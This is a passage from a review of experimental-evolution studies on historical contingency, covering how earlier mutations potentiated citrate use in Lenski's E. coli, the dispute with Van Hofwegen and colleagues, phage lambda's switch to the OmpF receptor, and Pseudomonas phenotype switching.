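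The evidence is much stronger for the change within C3 than for the earlier one. Success was so rare in C1 and C2 that clones from before the split could have failed by chance. The replays included 60 evolved clones from the first 15,000 generations. If each had the same 2.6% chance of success as the clones from C1 and C2, there would be about a 20% chance that all 60 would fail. Counting the ancestor's 200 cultures in the largest replay experiment as another 20 clones lowers that chance only to about 12%.

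### Epistasis or an easier rearrangement

The 2008 study did not determine whether potentiation worked through epistasis or by making the final mutation more likely to occur. To test for epistasis, the team tried several times to insert a single active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and see whether the trait was weaker than in C3. These attempts failed, perhaps because the team identified successful insertions by testing for citrate use, and a single copy had produced an extremely weak trait even in a C3 clone. They instead put the many-copy plasmid into the ancestor and one clone from each branch.

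All four strains could then grow on citrate. The ancestor and the C1 and C2 clones grew poorly, with long delays and large differences between replicate cultures, while the C3 clone grew quickly and consistently. Every strain received the same plasmid, so the difference must come from other genes, which is good evidence of epistasis. But the test used only one clone from each branch and far more copies of *citT* than the first citrate users had, so it can't show how those first mutants would have fared in another genetic background. It also offers little support for a potentiating change shared by all three branches, since the C1 and C2 clones grew poorly, like the ancestor.

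The team also examined 19 mutants in which citrate use had evolved again. All 19 had mutations affecting *citT*, but of several kinds, which suggests that C3 did not merely make one particular rearrangement easier. If it had, most of the mutants should have had that rearrangement. Eight had duplications similar to the original, though no two had the same boundaries. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA that carries its own promoters had inserted itself into the end of *citG*, just before *citT*. The mutations in the remaining five included two much larger duplications, a deletion, and an inversion that put *citT* behind the promoter of an unrelated gene.

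This variety is evidence against the idea that potentiation made one particular rearrangement more likely. The trait is also unlikely to have required one exceptionally rare mutation in Ara−3, since there were many ways to switch on *citT*. The team could not rule out a mutation that made this part of the chromosome more prone to rearrangements in general, including insertions of mobile DNA.

### A mutation that helped cells eat acetate

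Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified one potentiating mutation in *gltA*, the gene for citrate synthase. This enzyme produces citrate inside the cell as the first step in the tricarboxylic acid cycle, which supplies energy and building blocks. Most of the strong citrate users had two mutations in *gltA*, one from before the trait arose and one from after. Researchers had previously suspected that *gltA* mutations belonged to the refinement stage.

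NADH, which the citric acid cycle produces, normally slows citrate synthase. The first mutation, *gltA1*, made the enzyme much less sensitive to NADH, raising the inhibition constant from 1.7 to 30.2 micromoles per litre.

The *gltA1* mutation helped some cells use acetate, which *E. coli* releases while growing on glucose and eats once the glucose is gone. The team tested the mutation in two Cit− clones from generation 25,000. In the usual medium, it gave one clone an advantage of about 3.5% and had no detectable effect on the other, but both benefited when the team added acetate. In the ancestor, *gltA1* made growth worse in medium with added acetate, so its benefit depended on earlier mutations. Selection could therefore favour it thousands of generations before citrate use evolved, for a reason unrelated to citrate.

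To test whether *gltA1* had potentiated the trait, the team took the earliest known citrate user and a version of it that had lost the *citT* duplication, and restored the ancestral *gltA* in both. They then compared the effect of the duplication with and without *gltA1*. The duplication was approximately neutral with *gltA1*, but without *gltA1* it greatly delayed growth and put the cells at a severe disadvantage. They proposed that CitT drains succinate from the cell and that more active citrate synthase helps replace it.

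The potentiated branch nearly disappeared before the trait evolved. The team found *gltA1* in the population at generation 25,000, but by generation 30,000 its frequency had fallen below their detection limit, which was somewhere between 1% and 5%. It reached nearly 100% by generation 33,500 because the citrate users that carried it spread.

Once the *dctA* mutation had made citrate use efficient, *gltA1* became harmful. At least eight different second mutations in or beside *gltA* each reached 5% or more of the population, and one of them had taken over by generation 38,000. Those the team studied reduced the activity of citrate synthase. In a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism, the best rate for the citrate synthase reaction is about 30% higher for growth on acetate than on glucose, but zero when citrate is the only food. Someone who studied only later citrate users would find the enzyme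 less active than the ancestor's and might not suspect that higher activity had once helped the trait survive.

### A first step that became harmful and then recovered

Quandt's team had tested the effect of *gltA1* on the duplication only in a late genome. Leon and colleagues tested genomes from across the population's history, which the 2012 study had been unable to do. They inserted a single active copy of *citT* into the chromosomes of the ancestor and 23 evolved Cit− clones, then competed each strain against one with an empty version of the insert. They first checked the method on the strain that had lost its duplication, where the insert gave an advantage of 2.4%, close to the 2.2% they measured for the original duplication.

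In the ancestor, the active copy raised fitness by about 1.0%, close to the smallest effect such competitions can detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 evolved clones, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%. Leon and colleagues call these clones "anti-potentiated". They grouped neighbouring clones on the family tree to estimate how the effect changed along the lineage that led to the citrate users.

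| Part of the lineage | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000–20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000–27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Generations 29,000–31,500 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The 2012 account described at least two steps towards citrate use, but these measurements suggest that the population first moved away from it. They also suggest a different role for *gltA1*. The ancestor could tolerate active *citT* without *gltA1*, so the mutation seems to have mattered because earlier changes in Ara−3 had made *citT* harmful. *gltA1* was also not enough on its own, since one of the two generation-25,000 clones in which Quandt's team had studied it was among the most severely anti-potentiated.

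Even at the end, active *citT* was not clearly more beneficial than it had been at the start. Leon and colleagues attribute the long delay partly to clonal interference. Early in the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose by more than 1% or 2%, so a weak citrate user would probably have lost to cells carrying one of them. As the population adapted, the remaining improvements became smaller. The team used two models to estimate the benefit of a typical successful mutation at each point in the population's history. By generation 29,000, activating *citT* gave a larger benefit than the typical successful mutation. No experiment has replayed this competition directly, so this part of the explanation depends on the models.

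The team also tested whether other kinds of cells in the population had given citrate users an advantage. They added the competing strains to a sample from generation 31,000, so that the sample made up about 99% of the cells. The citrate users' advantage was 0.9%, lower than in the ordinary competition, so there was no sign that the other cells had helped.

Competition explains the delay in the flasks better than it explains the replays on plates. Citrate was the only food on those plates, so a slow start mattered little, and rivals could not overtake the citrate users by growing faster on glucose. Leon and colleagues expect such conditions to hide the effects they measured. Yet in the first of the two plate experiments, all the citrate users came from clones of generation 32,000 or later.

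The two tests differ especially clearly for one generation-20,000 clone, which produced citrate users twice in the largest replay experiment yet belongs to the group in which active *citT* was harmful in the flask. The plates measured how readily cells could evolve growth on citrate when they had nothing else to eat, while the competitions measured whether a weak citrate user could survive alongside glucose eaters, so a clone can do well on one test and badly on the other. The epistasis in the plasmid experiment may account for some of the results on plates.

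### Mutations still to identify

Most of the mutations behind these changes remain uncertain. Leon and colleagues found a mutation in *nadR*, which regulates the cell's supply of NAD coenzymes, on the part of the family tree where *citT* became harmful. Mutations in *gltA* and in *arcB*, which regulates the tricarboxylic acid cycle, arose where the harm disappeared. Another mutation, near a group of genes for making amino acids, arose around when the benefit returned. Of these, only *gltA1* is supported by direct evidence, from an experiment that removed it and measured how the effect of *citT* changed. The 2012 team had also suspected *arcB* but could not move its mutation between strains. Quandt's team later put that mutation into the ancestor and found that it improved growth on acetate, but did not test it together with *citT*.

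There may be many other candidates for potentiating mutations. In *Probing the deep genetic basis of a novel trait in Escherichia coli*, Jagdish, Morris and colleagues (2020) report a preliminary screen that found 111 genes apparently necessary for the citrate trait. About 32% of them take part in core metabolism and another 22% encode transporters. A change in any of these genes could in principle affect the odds of the trait evolving, but the screen identified genes the trait needs, not potentiating mutations.

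The candidates may also help explain why the other 11 populations have not evolved the trait. All 12 populations acquired mutations in *nadR*, and nearly all acquired mutations in *arcB*. Mutations in *gltA* were much less common, and persisted in only one other population that kept the ancestor's low mutation rate. Perhaps most populations lost the potential for citrate use and few regained it. Leon's team worked only with Ara−3 and the ancestor, so to test this, researchers would have to insert active *citT* into clones from the other populations.

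### Citrate users that grow badly

The citrate trait was still far from fully refined when the citrate users took over. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, started 24 populations from citrate users from generation 33,000. The populations evolved for 2,500 generations, half with citrate as their only food and half in the usual mixture of glucose and citrate.

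The populations generally evolved faster growth and shorter delays before growth began, but some clones did worse than their ancestors. In direct competitions on citrate alone, two clones that had evolved in that medium were substantially less fit than their ancestors. Results for whole populations varied so much between repeated tests that only two of the 12 citrate-only populations showed a convincing gain in fitness on citrate. Selection again commonly targeted *gltA*, the gene that encodes citrate synthase. Eleven of the clones from citrate-only populations had new mutations in it, compared with three from the populations that also had glucose.

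The team also used dyes to distinguish living cells from dead ones. After 24 hours in the usual medium, 10.7% of the original ancestor's cells were dead, compared with 29.6% for a citrate user from generation 33,000 and 39.9% for one from generation 50,000. When the team grew two of the newly evolved clones on citrate alone, just over half of the cells were dead, though the result for one clone came from a single culture.

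These tests covered only five clones, too few to show how widespread the problem was. The clone from generation 50,000 also came from a lineage with a defect in DNA repair, so some of its deaths may have had other causes. But the clone from generation 33,000 predates that defect, and its death rate was already almost three times the ancestor's. In one clone that had evolved for 2,500 generations on glucose and citrate, only 12.4% of cells were dead in that medium, which suggests that further mutations can reduce the deaths. In the main Ara−3 population, deaths apparently remained high nearly 20,000 generations after the trait arose.

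## The dispute over how rare citrate use is

Lenski's populations took more than 31,000 generations to produce one lineage of citrate users. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) reported 46 independent Cit+ mutants, many of which had appeared within weeks. They argued that the long delay came from the way Lenski's laboratory grows its bacteria, not from a need for earlier mutations. Lenski and Blount accepted most of the data but rejected the argument, and the two groups still disagree.

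### Starving bacteria in citrate

The Idaho group started from the Cit+ mutant reported in 1982. Barry Hall had been trying to get *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain, to grow on an unusual sugar compound. The culture grew after 14 days, but it was using the citrate in the medium. The group wanted to know why citrate use had appeared within two weeks in Hall's culture when it took 15 years in Lenski's experiment.

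They suspected that the type of selection made the difference. Hall's cells had no other food, so only a citrate user could grow. This is called direct selection. In Lenski's flasks, every cell grows on glucose first, and a weak citrate user gains very little over its neighbours.

To test this, Van Hofwegen and colleagues used ordinary *E. coli* K-12, three K-12 strains that each lacked one gene, and two strains of *E. coli* B, including REL606, the ancestor of Lenski's populations. In the harshest treatment, they put about three billion K-12 cells into a flask with citrate as the only food and left them there. In one flask, the number of living cells fell by about 90% over 23 days before a citrate user started to multiply. This treatment yielded six mutants, five of them within about six weeks.

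The other treatments were closer to Lenski's. Besides citrate, the medium contained a little glucose or glycerol, enough for about six generations of growth. The cells used this up overnight and starved for the rest of the week before the team moved 1% of the culture into fresh medium. With four times as much citrate as in Lenski's medium, 14 of 15 K-12 flasks produced citrate users, most of them after two to five transfers, or 12 to 30 generations. The team then lowered the citrate to Lenski's concentration and ran the weekly transfers for nine weeks. Citrate users arose in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, four of 12 flasks of the other B strain and six of 12 flasks of REL606.

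The phrase "12 generations" exaggerates the contrast with Lenski's experiment, because these cells spent most of their time not dividing. Twelve generations take about two weeks with weekly transfers and less than two days with daily ones. Even so, nine weeks is only about 1% of the 15 years in Lenski's experiment.

The mutations were of familiar kinds. K-12 cells without the citrate transporter gene *citT* never became Cit+, and cells without the succinate transporter gene *dctA* became Cit+ only once, after 134 days. The team sequenced four genomes from two separate origins of the trait. In one lineage, a weak citrate user had about four copies of the *citT* region, and its stronger descendant also had a mobile piece of DNA inserted just before *citT*. In the other lineage, a rearrangement had put *citT* behind the promoter of a gene that starving cells express heavily. The strong citrate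 users in both lineages had extra copies of *dctA*.

Both sequenced lineages, however, were K-12. The REL606 mutants grew only weakly on citrate, to a density barely above the team's threshold for detecting citrate users, and the team did not try to refine them. The evidence that direct selection follows the same genetic route as Lenski's experiment is therefore good for K-12 but indirect for REL606, the strain Lenski used.

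### The case against contingency

Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave several reasons for the delay. They thought the daily dilutions kept removing cells with extra copies of *citT* before those cells could improve. Citrate users that did survive started growing late, so they competed poorly against cells specialised for glucose. Glucose also represses *dctA*, which leaves a cell little time each day to recover succinate. Finally, REL606 lacks five base pairs in *dcuS*, a gene that K-12 uses to switch on *dctA*, so it needs an extra mutation to use citrate efficiently.

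In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, a commentary in the same issue, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) developed the point about dilution into a model. Dense cultures run low on oxygen, so cells may express their citrate genes slightly once the glucose is gone. A cell with an extra copy of the whole region would then grow a little better than its neighbours. As its descendants multiply and gain more copies, there are more places where a rare rearrangement could put *citT* behind an active promoter. Selection favours every step in this model, so no neutral mutation has to come first.

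Under daily transfer, selection for citrate use is intermittent, and Roth and Maisnier-Patin argue that the early steps rarely survive the periods without it. Duplications are common but unstable. In the related bacterium *Salmonella*, a cell with a duplication has about a 1% chance of losing it in each generation, so about 6% of such a lineage would lose the extra copy over the 6.6 generations of a daily cycle. The remaining cells would have to make up for this loss, and for any slower growth the duplication caused, during the hours without glucose. Leon and colleagues estimate that a daily cycle has 16 to 18 such hours; a weekly cycle has about 160.

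The extra time also helps a lineage get through the transfer itself. If 1% of the cells go into the next flask, a lineage of *n* cells has a chance of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

of sending at least one. That is 1% for a single cell, 63% for 100 cells and 99% for 500. The dilution is the same in both regimes, but a weak citrate user has far longer to multiply before a weekly transfer.

This plausibly explains why citrate users were slow to appear in all 12 populations, but it doesn't explain the replay results. Daily transfer and the *dcuS* defect were present from the first generation, so neither can account for late clones from Ara−3 producing citrate users more often than early clones under the same conditions. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that changing the selection has a large effect, but that doesn't rule out an effect of the starting clone's generation, which Blount's team had tested while keeping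 the conditions the same.

The groups also use "potentiation" differently. Van Hofwegen and colleagues apply the word to the amplification of *citT*, which already gives weak growth on citrate. The step they report as taking as few as 12 generations is one that Blount would call actualization.

### Lenski and Blount's reply

Blount and Lenski responded the same month in an essay on Lenski's blog. Sandwalk's blog post *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes the essay at length. Blount and Lenski agreed that *E. coli* can evolve to use citrate in the presence of oxygen, that this takes weeks or longer, that the mutations rearrange DNA around *citT*, and that the starting strain affects the outcome. They objected to the interpretation of the results, not to "the experiments and data".

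They pointed out that their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks, when they spread clones with the right genetic background on plates where citrate was the only food. They had never tried to make the trait evolve quickly in the long-term experiment, so faster evolution under other conditions did not change how slow and rare it had been in that experiment. In the comments on Sandwalk, Lenski attributed the difference in speed to a different selective environment and, in most cases, a different starting genotype.

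The general point is right, but this reply does not address the most awkward result. The ancestor produced no citrate users in 210 cultures on Blount's plates, but it produced them in half the flasks in Idaho. The right genetic background was evidently not necessary under the weekly regime. Leon and colleagues later argued that starvation hides the effect of potentiating mutations. Their argument fits the Idaho flasks better than Blount's plates, where the starting generation still seemed to matter.

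The Idaho paper also stated that no new genetic information had evolved, meaning no gene with a new function. Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, and critics of evolution often make similar claims. Blount and Lenski answered that this was like denying that *On the Origin of Species* contained new information because its words had appeared in other books. In their view, a genome also carries information about how to survive in an environment, and a mutation that lets a cell live on citrate adds to that information.

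Both groups agree that the mutations rearranged existing DNA. Whether that counts as new information depends on how information is defined. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a report in The Scientist, Taylor called the debate "more about semantics than science". That is fair for this part of the dispute, but the disagreement over why the trait took so long to appear is about facts.

### Rare mutation or rare establishment

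A trait can be rare because the mutation that produces it seldom occurs, or because cells with the mutation seldom survive long enough to spread. Earlier mutations could affect either. Published estimates of the rarity of citrate use often mix the two.

Minnich and Hovde put the chance of activating *citT* at about one in 100,000, based on how common gene amplifications are in general. If that is right, each of Lenski's populations would produce about 5,000 such cells a day, and whether citrate use evolved would depend almost entirely on whether these cells survived. Blount's team had measured a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ in potentiated clones. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the team counted only cells whose descendants formed visible colonies on citrate, which probably took a further mutation. We cannot tell from either figure how often a *citT*-activating mutation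 occurred in Lenski's flasks.

Minnich and Hovde then multiplied their figure by the chance of the *dctA* mutation, between one in a billion and one in ten billion, to get roughly 10⁻¹⁴ for both mutations. They argue that this is consistent with one success in some 10¹⁴ cells, without any need for contingency. But one event cannot test such a rough estimate, and the multiplication assumes that selection did not spread the first mutation before the second occurred. In Ara−3, weak citrate users made up 19% of the population at generation 32,500, or about 95 million cells at the end of a day. The spread of weak citrate use made strong use likely, since even a one-in-ten-billion mutation should occur about every 100 days in that many cells.

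This is dependence on an earlier event, one of the two senses of contingency that Zion and colleagues distinguish. Minnich and Hovde argue mainly against the other sense, a rare accident. They stress that strong and weak selection led to the same kinds of mutation in *citT* and *dctA*, which is good evidence that the genetic route is repeatable but little evidence of how the odds of taking it changed over time.

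The best-supported explanation for the rarity is that new citrate users struggle to survive. The evidence comes from the near-disappearance of the first citrate users in Ara−3 and from the competitions that Leon and colleagues ran. In the Idaho flasks, a longer period of starvation let citrate users establish themselves quickly. However, the Idaho group did not run daily transfers alongside the weekly ones, so the comparison with Lenski's experiment also involves a different medium and larger cultures. A rough calculation suggests that the Idaho flasks held about three times as many cells as Lenski's, far too small a difference to explain the result.

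Earlier mutations also changed the odds of survival, as Quandt and colleagues showed for the *gltA* mutation that helped cells eat acetate. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, a later paper from Lenski's group, describes the citrate trait as contingent on the earlier evolution of acetate use. No one yet knows whether any earlier mutation made the *citT* rearrangements themselves more frequent.

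The Idaho results show that genetic background matters. At the lower citrate concentration, K-12 evolved citrate use in 15 of 16 flasks, and the two B strains together in 10 of 24. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times (Fisher's exact test). The *dcuS* defect is a likely cause, since it prevents both B strains from growing on succinate. The genetic difference existed before the experiment began, so it is not a case of potentiation during the experiment, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only the conditions matter.

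### Four frequencies for one trait

National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* put the odds of a bacterium evolving citrate use at one in ten trillion per generation, as if the trait had a single rate. The experiments show that the estimated rate depends heavily on how researchers look for the trait.

| Starting strain | Conditions | Time allowed | What counted as success | Result |
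|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's ancestor | Daily transfer, glucose and citrate | 3,700 generations | Cloudy culture or positive citrate test | 0 of 6 |
| Lenski's ancestor | Plates with citrate only | 45 days | Visible colony | 0 of 200 |
| Lenski's ancestor | Weekly transfer, glucose or glycerol and citrate | 9 weeks | Density above a threshold | 6 of 12 |
| K-12 | Weekly transfer, glucose or glycerol and citrate | 9 weeks | Density above a threshold | 15 of 16 |

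Luria and Delbrück's method gives a rough estimate of the gap. If half of the ancestor's weekly flasks had no citrate users, the average number of successful origins per flask was −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Each flask produced around 14 billion cells over the nine weeks, so the rate was about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per cell. That is more than 100 times the upper limit Blount's team had found for the same strain on plates.

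The hundredfold difference reflects how the mutants were grown and detected, not a difference in mutation rate. Cells in the weekly flasks could multiply between mutations, and the team could count them after a slight increase in density, whereas a cell on a plate had to found a visible colony. The extra food also mattered. According to the paper's list of strains, five of the six REL606 mutants came from flasks with glycerol and only one from a flask with glucose, the sugar in Lenski's medium. The measured frequency can therefore depend on the starting genotype, the selection regime, the length of the experiment and the method of detection.

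The most useful next experiment would compare the ancestor and the potentiated Ara−3 clones under the weekly regime. If starvation hides potentiation, as Leon and colleagues argue, the two should evolve citrate use about equally often. Van Hofwegen and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in 2016, reviving frozen samples from all 12 populations and giving them longer periods without glucose. The other 11 populations may still be able to evolve citrate use, since none of the 12 had deleted *citT* or *dctA* by generation 50,000.

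Minnich and Hovde also think that if Lenski had started with K-12, all 12 flasks would probably have become Cit+ quickly. Researchers could test this under his conditions with daily transfers of K-12, or of REL606 with a repaired *dcuS* gene. The results would show how much of the delay came from the choice of strain.

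## Counts from a virus and a soil bacterium

Citrate use evolved in only one of Lenski's 12 populations, so researchers had a single successful lineage to trace. In another experiment, Justin Meyer, Lenski and colleagues grew a virus with its bacterial host in 96 separate flasks, and in 24 of them the virus evolved a new way of entering cells. They published the results in 2012 as *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation in phage lambda*.

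### Four mutations that work only together

Phage lambda (λ) is a virus that infects bacteria. It starts an infection by attaching its tail protein, J, to LamB, a protein in the outer membrane of *E. coli*. In the 24 successful populations, λ evolved the ability to attach to another membrane protein, OmpF. Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer (2016), in *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus*, note that nobody had seen λ do this in decades of intensive research.

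The host was REL606, the ancestor of the long-term populations. Every day for 20 days, the team moved 1% of each culture, bacteria and viruses together, into fresh medium and froze a sample of what remained. OmpF use appeared after 12 days on average (range 9 to 18). Burmeister and colleagues give the same count of 24 out of 96, a rate of 25% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 35%).

All the viruses that could use OmpF had mutations in the same four parts of the gene for J. Two had to be particular changes at particular positions, another could be at either of two neighbouring positions, and the last could be at any of several positions within a stretch of 31 bases. None of the viruses the team tested with only three of the four mutations could infect through OmpF. λ could hardly have acquired all four at once, since Meyer put the chance at about one in a thousand trillion trillion, as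 The New York Times (2012) reported.

Burmeister and colleagues tested why selection had favoured the earlier mutations. They took one virus from each of six successful populations, sampled four days before OmpF use appeared there, and competed it against the ancestral virus. All six attached to the original host faster than the ancestor did. Four were clearly fitter than the ancestor on that host, and all six were clearly fitter on a resistant host that makes less LamB. Selection had favoured the early mutations because they helped λ use its original receptor, LamB.

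A mutation that successful populations share need not be necessary for the new trait. Five of the same six viruses had an identical change at position 3119 of the gene, which is not one of the four mutations required to use OmpF. The repetition is good evidence that selection favoured the change. To find out which mutations are required, researchers have to test viruses that lack one mutation at a time.

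### Why most of the viruses failed

The bacteria evolved too, and by day 8 nearly all the cells in every population had a mutation in *malT*, a gene that switches on LamB production, and were largely resistant to the original virus. This happened in the 72 failures as well as the 24 successes, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

Other host mutations did differ between the populations, and Meyer's team found that some of them prevented λ from evolving to use OmpF. *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host*, a later study of λ, describes mutations in the *manYZ* genes that interfere with the passage of the virus's DNA into the cell. Using OmpF does not overcome this block, because the virus still has to get its DNA inside. Mutations in *malT* usually come first, since the gene contains a repetitive sequence in which 25-base duplications are common. They can also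 save the cell a little energy, whereas *manYZ* mutations are more harmful to it. λ therefore usually has some time to adapt to the shortage of LamB before *manYZ* mutations block its entry.

Anyone who studied only the 24 successes would have found *malT* mutations in all of them but could have missed the mutations that stopped λ in other populations. Some of the failed populations could have succeeded with more time, since the experiment ended after 20 days and the slowest success took 18.

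The 2012 paper held that the viral mutations arose only after the host had reduced its LamB. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) revised this order after viruses from one successful population were sequenced. A mutation in the gene for J appeared within a day, while *malT* mutations took five to eight days to spread. In competitions, λ's first mutation was beneficial only on the original host. It also led selection to favor resistant bacteria, because *malT* mutants had no significant advantage against the original virus but did have one against its descendants. λ's next mutation became beneficial only once resistant cells were common.

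This sequence comes from one population, and others may have differed. Burmeister and colleagues tested six viruses. The resistant host increased the advantage of four, reduced that of one and made little difference to the sixth.

To examine more than one path, Gupta and colleagues built viruses with many combinations of ten mutations and competed them all at once. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, they measured the fitness of 580 on the original host and 131 on the resistant one. They then simulated λ's evolution on the two fitness landscapes. The simulated viruses acquired the OmpF mutations more often when the host switched from original to resistant partway through than with either host alone, and the increase was significant for seven of nine schedules. The team filled in missing fitness values with the average of neighbouring genotypes, and 87% of the values for the resistant host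 were missing. They report that the result held when they controlled for the missing data, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### Replaying the virus's evolution

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with different starting combinations of virus and host.

| Starting virus | Starting host | Populations that evolved OmpF use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 of 12 |
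| Original | Resistant | 0 of 12 |
| One or two mutations short of OmpF use | Resistant | 16 of 24 |

With the original virus and host, three of 12 populations succeeded, again a quarter. None of the 12 succeeded when the host was resistant from the start, as the team had expected if λ must first adapt to the original host. If only these two groups are compared, a difference this large would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The team instead compared the zero with the established rate of one in four, at which 12 straight failures would occur about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the 25% as exact, but the 2012 count is consistent with rates from 17% to 35%.

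The 16 successes show that the resistant host does not prevent λ from evolving to use OmpF once the virus has most of the necessary changes. The team did not test those more advanced viruses on the original host, so it is unclear whether resistance helped. The resistant strain also often mutated back to sensitivity, and the original virus could not have survived the daily transfers without those sensitive cells.

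The odds can depend on stability as well as on the number of missing mutations. In *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, researchers removed one essential mutation from a virus that could use OmpF, which left a precursor that was less stable in heat than the ancestral λ. They then selected for heat stability and found two mutations that each restored it to the ancestral level. Viruses with either stabilising mutation were less likely to evolve OmpF use than the unstable precursor, although all three lacked the same essential mutation.

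### Two lines that switch at random

An experiment with the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* produced only two successes. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) reviews this experiment, in which their group repeatedly selected for colonies that looked different. They started 12 lines from one strain and grew them alternately in still and shaken tubes. After three days in each, they spread the cells on plates, excluded colonies that looked like the one that had founded the round, and started the next round from a single colony of a new type. The procedure imitates an immune system, which destroys the common types of a microbe and leaves rare ones to regrow.

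For eight rounds, every line met this demand with new mutations that changed how its colonies looked. In the ninth round, bacteria in two of the 12 lines evolved to switch at random between two forms, one with a thick capsule around the cell and one without. A single cell of either form has descendants of both, so some always look different from the founder. Biologists call this bet hedging, because varied offspring spread the risk from changing conditions.

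One of the two, line 1, had acquired nine mutations. The last changed a single base in *carB*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make pyrimidines, which cells need for DNA and RNA. When the team put this mutation into the original ancestor, the ancestor began to switch as well, so the trait did not depend on the earlier eight mutations. The team concluded that the trait's spread did depend on them, because they had left the line less fit than the original ancestor, which gave the new switchers weaker competitors.

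The ancestor also had some ability to switch. Gallie, Libby and colleagues (2015), in *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution*, found capsules on about one cell in 625 in the ancestor, compared with one in 12 in the evolved switcher. The *carB* mutation had amplified an existing mechanism. Whether switching counts as new depends on whether one looks at colonies, which had never visibly switched before, or at single cells.

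### The same trait through different genes

Gallie and colleagues then repeated the last step by starting 36 populations from line 1's final non-switching ancestor and putting them through one more round. Six produced switchers, five with mutations in *carB* and one with a mutation in *pyrH*, another gene in the same pyrimidine pathway.

The other successful line, line 6, had evolved the trait through a mutation in *rpoD*, a gene that controls the activity of many growth genes. In *Repeated Phenotypic Evolution by Different Genetic Routes in Pseudomonas fluorescens SBW25* (Gallie, Bertels and colleagues, 2019), 56 populations were restarted from just before that mutation. They produced nine switchers, all with mutations in *rpoD*.

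The 15 new successes make it very unlikely that the difference in genes was luck, which the two original successes alone could not rule out. If the two lines had been equally prone to both kinds of mutation, a perfect split between them would occur about one time in 5,000.

The team also put each line's mutation into the other line. The *rpoD* change caused switching in line 1 and the *carB* change caused it in line 6, but in competition each line's own mutation won. Both kinds of mutation presumably arise in both lines, and the lines' different histories determine which kind prevails, even though the lines had been apart for only a few weeks. The two mutations seem to converge at the molecular level, since both raise the activity of genes for ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, and this increased activity makes capsule production more likely.

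The replays are also weak evidence that the odds of evolving switching had risen. About one population in six evolved it in a single round from either starting point. If the chance had been the same in each of the five rounds in still tubes, about seven of the original 12 lines would be expected to evolve switching, but only two did. The comparison is imperfect because the team searched every replay population for switchers, but in the original experiment they kept one colony per line and may have discarded others that could switch.

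Competition between whole lineages can favour another way of switching. In a later experiment from Rainey's group, Barnett and colleagues (2025, *Experimental evolution of evolvability*) made lineages compete for survival. The survivors had evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates unusually often, which let them switch rapidly between states.

### Giving populations different histories

Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, gave populations different genetic histories rather than tracing successful lineages backwards to work out which past mutations mattered. *E. coli* grown in culture tubes often evolves early on to form a film at the surface, where there is more oxygen, using hair-like structures called fimbriae. The team deleted *fimA*, a gene essential for the usual fimbriae, from the ancestor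 of half their 24 populations. Six populations with the gene and six without it evolved in tubes, and the same numbers evolved in well-mixed flasks, where a film is of little use. The experiment lasted 91 days, or about 215 generations.

The deletion helped at first. The ancestor without *fimA* outcompeted the normal one in both kinds of vessel, since it no longer spent resources making fimbriae that did it little good. But in the tubes, the normal populations evolved to form more film. Those without *fimA* formed none, and their fitness rose by an average of only 4%, compared with 29% to 40% in the other three groups.

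Part of that gap could arise because the cells without *fimA* started with an advantage and so had less to gain. Patton and colleagues therefore competed the evolved normal populations against the ancestor without *fimA*. They found that the evolved populations had overtaken it, although the evidence from the tubes was marginal (*p* = 0.047).

The genomes differed too. All six normal populations in tubes had insertions that disrupted a gene called *nlpD*, and none of the six without *fimA* did. A split this complete would arise by chance about two times in a thousand. The team confirmed the pattern by deleting *nlpD* from both ancestors, which was beneficial only in normal cells growing in tubes.

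Patton and colleagues call the loss of *fimA* an evolutionary "dead end". *E. coli* has 11 other sets of genes for fimbriae that are normally switched off, and at least six of these sets work when researchers activate them, yet none of the six populations evolved to use one. However, that result is compatible with a chance of up to about 39% that any given population would do so, and the experiment lasted 215 generations, far fewer than the 31,000 that citrate use took to evolve. The experiment is good evidence that the deletion changed what evolved, but not that the populations could never have escaped its effects.

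### Comparing winners with losers

Suppose researchers sequence 12 populations and find a mutation only in the one that evolved a new trait. If the mutation had nothing to do with the trait, it would still turn up in that population one time in 12, or about 8% of the time, so even a perfect match between mutation and outcome cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. After thousands of generations, the successful population will also have many mutations that the others lack. If two populations evolved the trait, the probability of a perfect match by chance would be one in 66. That would be persuasive for one gene chosen in advance, but not for the best match in a search of the whole genome.

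With 24 successes out of 96, a mutation can be informative even if many of the failures have it too.

| Result | 95% interval for the rate | Chance that an irrelevant mutation is in every winner and no loser | Chance that an irrelevant mutation found in half the populations is in every winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.2% to 38% | 8% | 50% |
| 2 of 12 | 2% to 48% | 1.5% | 23% |
| 24 of 96 | 17% to 35% | negligible | about one in a billion |

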